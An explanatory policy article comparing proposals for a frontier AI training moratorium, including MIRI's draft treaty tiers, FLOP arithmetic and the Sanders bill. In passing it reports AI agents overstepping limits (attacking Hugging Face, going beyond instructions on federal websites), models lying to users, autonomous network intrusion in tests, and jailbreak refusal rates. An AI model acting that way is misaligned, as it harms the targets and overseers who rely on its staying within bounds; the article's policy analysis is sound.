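# Permitted activities and exemptions under a frontier AI training moratorium

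## What would a training moratorium stop, and what could carry on?

A frontier AI training moratorium is a binding halt, for a fixed or open-ended period, on training AI models above a stated limit. It is narrower than a ban on AI because it targets the next generation of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. People could still use existing chatbots and coding agents, and researchers could still study how today's systems work, unless the moratorium also restricted those activities.

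In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and stated that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. A binding agreement would also have to spell out which work stays lawful and how anyone could check. This is difficult because models are trained and used on the same machines.

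### How developers make and run a model

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with whatever a user types. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. A training run is the computation that sets the weights.

The first stage, usually the largest, is pre-training. The computer takes a stretch of text and uses the current weights to predict the next token (a fragment of text, roughly three-quarters of an English word). It then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this over trillions of tokens. In the next stage, post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a scoring program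 marks the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The weights do not change after that. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question.

Engineers measure the size of these computations in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb for training is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

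Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than that, starting with GPT-4, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the model treaty that its governance team published in November 2025 (the "MIRI draft"). MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

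These runs need specialised AI chips. The MIRI draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that training speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take almost 800 years on one H100, about 50 years on sixteen, and about a month on ten thousand.

### Why proposals act on training and not on use

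A regulator who wants to control large training runs has a fairly small number of big, expensive objects to count. MIRI puts the price of 16 H100s at very roughly $500,000 as of 2025, so ten thousand would come to around $300 million, not including the building or electricity. The chips also have to exchange results constantly during a run, which is why developers put them close together in a few large data centres. The supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

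Using a finished model involves nothing comparable for a regulator to count. The model is a file that people can copy. A thousand-token answer from the 100-billion-weight model above takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or half a second of one chip's time at the same 40% rate. Controlling use would mean controlling millions of users one by one, and the model would still exist for somebody to steal. A limit on training, if it holds, also limits which models anybody can run.

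A single answer takes little computation, but a popular service gives a great many. Fifty billion answers of a thousand tokens each would use as much computation as the 10²⁵ FLOP training run, and a company serving a billion a day would reach that total in 50 days. An inspector who sees ten thousand busy chips therefore learns very little about what they are doing, and detecting hidden training from outside is a separate technical problem. Reinforcement learning further blurs the line between training and inference, because much of its computation is inference that produces the model's attempts between weight updates.

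The other complication is that training gets cheaper over time. In the 2023 essay *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would be risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Because the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of builders was growing, they thought stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Controlling chips partly avoids the need for such surveillance, because it puts inspectors in data centres and leaves most people alone, but it works only while a dangerous model needs thousands of chips. MIRI's team accepts that better algorithms and hardware will lower that number, so the draft also restricts some research into training methods and chips. Research happens in people's heads and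 on ordinary laptops, so restricting it moves the proposal some way towards the regime the OpenAI leaders described.

### Three forms of permission

A moratorium can permit an activity through three legal forms, and the choice among them determines who must prove what to whom.

An exclusion leaves an activity outside the ban, so nobody has to apply for permission. The MIRI draft's rules for chip clusters start above 16 H100-equivalents, about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, so they don't cover household computers. Its research restrictions also allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. OpenAI's leaders made an early case for exclusions in 2023, in a passage that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They warned that holding much weaker technology to similar standards would water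 down the focus on the most powerful systems. Exclusions take little work to administer, but they depend entirely on a definition. If a developer misdescribes a project so that it seems to be excluded, inspectors may have no right to check.

Permission under monitoring allows work on condition that outsiders can watch it. In the MIRI draft, this covers training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer reports the code, the data and the expected FLOP, and an international technical body follows the run and can pause it. Ordinary large-scale inference would also fall into this category, because the draft moves every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, which are declared data centres whose chips are open to inspection. Operators would face delays and exposure of their trade secrets. Monitoring can also become similar to licensing, since the draft requires both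 American and Chinese on-site inspectors to approve a monitored run before it goes ahead.

An exemption is a decision by a named body to allow something that the ban would otherwise forbid. The MIRI draft lets its technical body authorise specialised training runs, for instance for narrow safety or medical purposes. Exemptions can deal with cases that the drafters did not foresee, and the applicant bears the burden of proof. But the body judging applications will need the expertise to recognise a bad one and enough independence to refuse a powerful government.

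### The activities in question

Most of the debate about what a moratorium should permit concerns five kinds of activity. They differ in what they do to a model's weights, and so in how close they come to the training that a moratorium forbids.

| Activity | Effect on weights | Loss if it had to stop | Possible way round the moratorium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running existing models | None | Nearly all present use of general-purpose AI | The models do research that makes the next model cheaper to train |
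| Adapting existing models | Further changes through post-training | Corrections, security fixes, versions for a particular trade or language | Repeated post-training adds up to a much more capable model |
| Narrow and scientific AI | New weights, for one field | New tools for medicine, weather and materials | A developer trains a general model under a scientific label |
| Safety research | Often changes them, in experiments | Much of the purpose of a pause | Methods for understanding models also help to build stronger ones |
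| A joint international laboratory | New weights, possibly at the frontier | A supervised route to more capable AI | Weights or know-how reach a member state's own programme |

Each of these permissions makes a moratorium less burdensome, but each may also give developers a way around it. The strictest version is not necessarily the safest. States want the benefits of AI and do not want to fall behind their rivals, so forbidding most of the activities in the table would give them strong reasons to stay out, or to sign and cheat. But a moratorium that allowed all of them on easy terms might stop very little. It is therefore useful to compare how much a permission is worth to the people who rely on it with how much forbidden capability a determined developer could gain through it.

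Running existing models (inference) does not change them, but it could still weaken a moratorium. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If that is right, models left running during a moratorium could be used to find training methods that need less computation, and a limit in FLOP would gradually allow stronger models than its drafters had in mind. That is an argument for restricting what the models work on or lowering the limit over time, but a weak one for switching them off, because almost everything people now get from general-purpose AI comes from inference.

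For safety research, the risk is that a moratorium is too strict and blocks the work it was meant to allow time for. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei argues for a slowdown and opposes a halt, but his point also applies to a moratorium. Researchers can use the time only if they are allowed to run current models and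 experiment on them, and some of those experiments involve training.

### The political situation in late 2026

No moratorium on frontier training is in force. The MIRI draft is only a model text, and a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders has not become law. In late September President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and to coordinate on safety, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A few days later he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,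 summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". By 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The pressure to slow down comes partly from inside the industry. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. OpenAI has twice voluntarily paused training of its latest models, first in July, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and again in September, hours after it disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Condon quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". These pauses differ from a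 moratorium mainly because OpenAI sets the condition for resuming and decides when it has met it.

Amodei's September essay is the fullest statement of the industry's alternative. He proposed that AI companies first give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He did, however, propose legal speed limits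 in that essay to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in *People must remain in control of the future*, and also asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would follow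 a breach. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The OpenAI proposal also differs from a training moratorium in its suggested measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. An inspector can add up the planned FLOP of a training run before it starts. Developers can forecast perplexity, but an outsider can confirm it only by testing the model, after at least part of the training has happened.

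## What do the published proposals allow?

Most published proposals for a moratorium set their limit in FLOP, but they put it in different places and treat people who train below it very differently. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), has the most detailed permission rules. It includes a commentary on each article and describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

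### The MIRI draft's tiers

The draft counts as a training run any computation that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. What a developer may do depends on the total:

- Below 10²² FLOP, the developer needs no approval and reports to nobody.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs written approval and may use only approved methods.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans the run.
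- Post-training has a lower ceiling of its own, 10²³ FLOP.

By the rule of thumb given earlier, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model with 7 billion weights on about 240 billion tokens. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute in the previous section's example, a developer could train a model with 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens.

In the middle, "monitored" tier, which covers medium-sized models, American and Chinese inspectors must approve each training run and can demand changes to it. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list kept by the draft's international technical body. The list covers model architectures, optimisers (the rules for adjusting weights), ways of preparing data and reinforcement learning algorithms. An earlier version of the article, on the book website If Anyone Builds It, let a developer go ahead if the international agency did not answer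 within 30 days or give notice that it needed longer. Under the later text, the developer cannot start without an approval, even if the inspectors never reply.

The separate ceiling for post-training deals with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have open weights, which anybody can download, so the ceiling is meant to prevent large modifications to them, not their use. The draft also counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a company could not resume an old pre-training run under the higher pre-training limit.

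DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) would also exceed it. Nobody could train a similar model from scratch, but people could keep running all three and adapt them with up to 10²³ FLOP of approved post-training, about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

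Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the 2025 frontier because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, they think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm, and they want a buffer against better algorithms. Their draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a developer could not excuse a violation by arguing that the model was harmless.

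### Why sixteen chips?

The draft has a rule on clusters above 16 H100-equivalents because these tiers would have little effect if people could train large models on uninspected machines. The threshold is based on a calculation of how long an illegal training run would take.

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second when it works with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format) it is about twice as fast. Scher and colleagues assume FP8 and 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their peak speed, and they describe this as realistic but optimistic:

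16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

At the previous section's slower rate (16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation), the same runs take about 18 days and five years. Switching to FP8 saves time but does not increase the number of operations allowed, because the draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full one.

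The owner of sixteen unmonitored chips can reach the lowest threshold in about a week, but would take far longer to reach the banned tier. The post-training ceiling is less secure. At the FP8 rate, someone with sixteen chips, or $500,000 of hardware, and a downloaded model could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days without an inspector present. The run would become illegal in the second week, when it passed 10²² FLOP without approval, but the authorities would have to learn of it from chip sales records, intelligence or an informer. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit on unmonitored chips might have to come down, for instance to eight. That would double all these times, but inspectors would have many more small clusters to find.

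### Hobbyists, universities and firms

The MIRI draft would barely affect hobbyists. A person with one H100 would need almost four months of continuous training to reach the draft's 10²² FLOP threshold. Hobbyists could also run any open-weight model that fits on their machines.

Whether a university's servers are covered depends largely on how they are arranged. The draft counts chips together if they share a site, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same task. A department with two eight-chip H100 servers stays within the limit, but if it puts a third in the same building, it has a covered cluster and must declare it. The chips might then have to move to a larger data centre, and the department would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't regard this as very onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. The rules are probably more of a nuisance for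 scientists who do no AI work, because the draft's examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer.

Companies would keep their data centres and could continue selling access to existing models. They would have 120 days to move all their clusters into declared facilities, which would be continuously inspected. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was being used for, the operator would have to switch the chips off. A frontier developer would have to stop its main activity, training the next general-purpose model, and most of its research into better training methods. It could still do research for specific applications, such as drug discovery.

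### Stricter and looser drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but forbids far more. States would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above it, whether civilian or military. Taken literally, this makes it illegal to keep a copy of DeepSeek-V3. The 50 to 100 models that the MIRI draft leaves running would all have to be deleted, including those whose weights are on private computers around the world, and it is hard to see how any state could do that.

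Miotti's draft would require anyone who develops or uses a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, risk assessments and information security. One H100 can reach 10²¹ FLOP in about twelve days at the FP8 rate, so the rules would cover many small research groups. The draft's articles contain no exemptions, even for medicine or research. Only a future international agency could lift the limit, once it has compelling evidence that it can build and deploy human-level AI safely.

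The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would bar general models more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety "can be guaranteed". A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² weights, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if its developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An international agency would also have to approve new training runs above a much lower size, for example one billion weights. A student with one H100 could train a model of that size on 20 billion tokens in about a day and a half, so an agency using that threshold would have to process huge numbers of harmless applications. The proposal does not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

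Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, focus more on how to enforce a limit than on where to set it. Under their "Compute Pause Button", chips would have tamper-proof caps on FLOP or would need a licence to keep working, so a forbidden run would fail even if its owner were willing to break the law. As examples, they give an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP and a cluster limit of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s, compared with sixteen in the MIRI draft. They concede that many of these hardware controls are not ready for use. The paper is also less independent of the other proposals than it may look, since one author belongs to PauseAI and most of the mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI.

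The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* instead proposes allowing development above a compute threshold by default, as long as auditors are satisfied. A network of national AI safety institutes would test each large model during development, and states would pause the work only if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. Strictly speaking, this is a licensing scheme with a power to stop projects, and a frontier company could carry on much as before until it failed a test.

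### The Sanders bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, is a national bill with a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban covers building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines this as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

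The pause proposed by Casar and Sanders would cover AI systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs.

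The pause would not cover a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3, or even one three times as large. The scope of the permanent ban is less clear, partly because its wording changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Sanders and Casar, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Under that wording, human-level AI would be permanently illegal. The later definition requires a system to outperform people, so a company might get permission for human-level AI once the pause ended. A press release of 3 September from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also included systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban.

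Press accounts also differ on how the bill treats early signs of superintelligence. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference could decide whether existing products stay legal. Scher and colleagues reported in 2025 that current models lie to their users, so if deception alone brings a system under the ban, the bill reaches much further than its 10²⁵ threshold suggests.

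The early summary of the bill lists no exception for research or medicine, but it is only a page of bullet points and may leave out exceptions in the full text. The penalties it lists are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

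### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | Free | Monitored or subject to approval | Banned | Who may make exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Training below 10²² FLOP; clusters up to 16 H100-equivalents | Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP; all work on larger clusters | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training above 10²³ | The technical body, subject to veto by either the US or China |
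| Compute-cap treaty (Miotti) | Systems below 10²¹ FLOP | Development and use from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Development, possession and use above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI of any size | Nobody, though a future agency could lift the limit |
| PauseAI | Narrow AI; training of small models | Training above about a billion weights; deployment | General models more powerful than GPT-4, unless safety is guaranteed | An international agency |
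| Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Training below the ceiling | Sale and ownership of advanced chips | Training above a ceiling such as 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulators, through licences |
| Conditional treaty (Existential Risk Observatory) | Development below a threshold set by safety institutes | Development above it, with audits | Only what the institutes find unacceptably risky | No exemption for an international research institute |
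| Sanders bill (Sanders and Casar) | Systems below 10²⁵ FLOP that escape the capability ban | After the pause, building, selling and deploying advanced AI | Superintelligence; during the pause, development at 10²⁵ FLOP or more | The Department of AI, by charter, for advanced AI only |

The proposals differ on whether to allow a new training run as large as DeepSeek-V3's. The MIRI draft and Miotti's treaty would ban it, and Miotti's treaty would also forbid anyone to own the resulting model. The Sanders bill and a 10²⁵ FLOP ceiling like the Pause Button's would allow it. PauseAI's FLOP limit would also allow it, but its capability test almost certainly would not, since a model near the 2025 frontier should outperform one from early 2023.

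The proposals disagree about deployment. PauseAI and the Sanders bill require approval before a developer releases a model, and Miotti would regulate use directly. The MIRI draft has no such step for a lawfully trained model. If the training limit is low enough, there will be no dangerous models to release, and regulators can leave users alone. Scher and colleagues say this only works if governments act early. Once running a model can cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI development, they think governments would have to control inference as well as training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously at that point. Amodei's account of how far AI was speeding up its own development by the summer of 2026 makes that judgement look dated and strengthens the case for some check on release or use. But approval before release would do nothing about open-weight models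 that people have already downloaded.

The proposals also disagree on whether to limit compute or capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, since that is what makes a model dangerous, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Under a pure capability ban, a company might learn that its training run was illegal only after finishing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Miotti, PauseAI and the Sanders bill use both criteria, which covers more cases but leaves a developer who stays under the compute limit unsure whether its run is legal.

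Even the compute-based proposals use capability tests, because a fixed compute limit goes out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the ceiling whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less computation. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would test models from the monitored tier for the same purpose, and its director could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days if delay would be a security risk.

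These adjustments could remove most of what the drafts permit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, well within the MIRI draft's monitored tier. To keep the permitted capability from rising over that time, the technical body would have to cut the limit on unrestricted training from 10²² to about 10²¹ FLOP, and the largest unmonitored cluster from sixteen H100s to two. Scher and colleagues expect the trend to reach ordinary consumer computers eventually, unless the draft's restrictions on research interrupt it.

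## Could today's models go on being used and adapted?

Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep serving models they had trained before the agreement, and anyone could keep running an open-weight model at home. Scher and colleagues based that permission on a judgement about the models of August 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and some newer ones may be too dangerous to leave entirely to their users.

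### The case for leaving them alone

A moratorium that doesn't restrict deployment would let people keep using today's AI models, although they would miss out on better ones later. Voters and firms would probably accept such a moratorium much more readily than a shutdown.

For open-weight models a shutdown isn't possible anyway, since nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

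Being allowed to run chips also gives states a reason to join. Under the draft, a member may own large clusters and run existing models on them as long as inspectors can watch, while sales of AI chips to non-members are subject to a presumption of denial. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues compare this to nuclear safeguards, under which a country without nuclear weapons may have nuclear materials if it accepts inspection. The incentive to join is weakened, though, because the draft does not stop non-members from renting chips in member states over the internet. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as something members could add.

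The drawback of this permission is that a government that decided to break the agreement would already own the AI chips. If members instead shut down their chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer to keep the chips, because they expect inspections to work and doubt the extra time is worth losing every use of AI.

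### Why adaptation has a limit

Post-training can turn an old model into a much better one. A developer who starts from a downloaded model skips pre-training and can spend the whole budget on improving it at chosen tasks. The draft therefore caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, even though it does not restrict ordinary use.

For a model with 100 billion weights, the rule of thumb from earlier gives:

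fine-tuning without approval: 10²² ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 17 billion tokens

fine-tuning up to the ceiling: 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 170 billion tokens

A hospital that wants a model to follow its record-keeping rules might need a few million tokens of examples. Most corrections and security fixes would also need far fewer than 17 billion tokens, so everyday adaptation could continue without an inspector.

Reinforcement learning uses up the allowance faster because the model must generate its attempts as well as learn from them. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to generate and 6 × 10¹⁵ to learn from. If inspectors count both, the ceiling allows about 12 million attempts. That is a lot of practice at programming or AI research, and the limit may not be low enough. Scher and colleagues themselves worry that someone could make fine-tuning much more effective, with little warning for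 inspectors.

The draft also sets the ceiling for each run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²² FLOP, save the model and continue training it in a new run. Negotiators could fix this with a lifetime limit for each model, but inspectors would then need to know the training history of every set of weights that a developer brings to them.

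### Are current models dangerous to run?

Scher and colleagues would extend controls to inference once models could cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI development. Their August 2025 judgement covered only AI research.

The best recent evidence on catastrophic harm is about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

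The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. At $168 each, attacks on a thousand such networks would cost $168,000, about a third of the price of sixteen H100s. The test conditions made the attacks easier in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

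Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results for the same model: a 100% success rate on simulated network attacks, but only 52% on evasion tasks and no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular still concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The two testers may mean different things by a hardened target. It probably also matters that AISI's range had no defenders, since a real company has some chance of noticing an intruder within 15 hours.

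OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. OpenAI applies the label to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Such attacks fall well short of the human extinction that MIRI fears, and Scher and colleagues do not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. Still, a government could hardly leave such a model open to everyone with its safeguards off.

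Much depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk. These are controls on inference, and the company could drop them at any time, so a moratorium that depended on them would have to make them compulsory.

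Such controls work only while the weights stay on a company's servers. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's monitoring and can try to train away its refusals. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that open-weight models were closer to the frontier in cyber capability than in 2025, when they lagged by 6 to 10 months. It warned that this did not predict whether they would match the frontier's more recent jumps. If they do, every month without a moratorium puts more dangerous capability beyond any later control on use. This seems to be one of the better arguments for acting early, and it doesn't depend on expecting superintelligence soon.

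The evidence on AI research has changed as well. According to Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. Writing code is only part of research, and someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes people as still important but expects the balance to shift substantially towards AI within several years. He thinks AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The 2025 judgement is therefore a weak basis for a treaty signed now.

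### How capability can grow without training

A moratorium on training fixes the weights of the best models, but people can still get more out of them.

The simplest way to get more from an existing model is to let it work for longer. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running the model's code, then 300 independent attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Reasoning models do something similar within a single answer, by writing out intermediate steps, checking them and starting again when something fails. Scher and colleagues saw OpenAI's first reasoning models as an early sign that progress might come to depend less on large training runs. Extra attempts help much less when answers are hard to check, as with a business strategy or a theory that takes years to test.

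Better tools help too. A model that can search documents, run programs and store notes can do things it couldn't do in a plain chat window. In the Zero Energy test, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Users can keep a good tool and give it to every later agent.

They can also run many agents at once. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 running a model with 100 billion weights produces about 2,000 tokens a second. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that needs no inspector under the MIRI draft, would produce 32,000, enough for about 600 agents working at 50 tokens a second each. Memory limits would lower the number, perhaps by a lot, but even a hundred agents working day and night would be a sizeable research group.

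Some of those agents could look for better training algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, somebody will be able to match DeepSeek-V3 with 10²² FLOP, and so without approval, in a little over five years. If automated research doubled the pace, so that the requirement fell ninefold each year, it would take about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

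The draft bans research of this kind, whether people or AI systems carry it out, and developers could not use a new algorithm in a monitored run until it was on the approved-methods list. But Scher and colleagues planned to enforce the ban mainly by watching people, through interviews, employment records and auditors inside companies. Scher points out that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models on consumer hardware. However, monitoring an AI agent's every step raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person that closely.

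He also guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of the earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. But one person who isn't deterred by the threat of prison could direct hundreds of agents, so the remaining effort might achieve more than the percentage suggests.

The draft is less clear about other ways of getting more from a model. Its list of restricted research names improvements to training methods, and the commentary adds inference algorithms. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models doesn't cover prompting. The international technical body may test models that developers train or adapt under the agreement, but the article doesn't clearly let it test older ones, which at the start would include all the strongest models. This looks like an oversight, since Scher and colleagues want the body to notice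 if new prompting methods make an old model perform much better.

### What governments could restrict, and at what cost

Governments could require large clusters to run only approved models. Inspectors would keep a digital fingerprint of each approved model's weights and compare it with the weights loaded on the chips. This would keep stolen or secretly trained models out of monitored facilities. It would also hinder adaptation, because any fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. A company that updates its customer-service model every week would need 52 approvals a year, or a rule that allows small changes. The check would not restrict what people ask an approved model to do. Scher includes the idea among 28 possible ways of verifying a ban on AI research, but gives it the lowest priority of the five that apply to declared chips.

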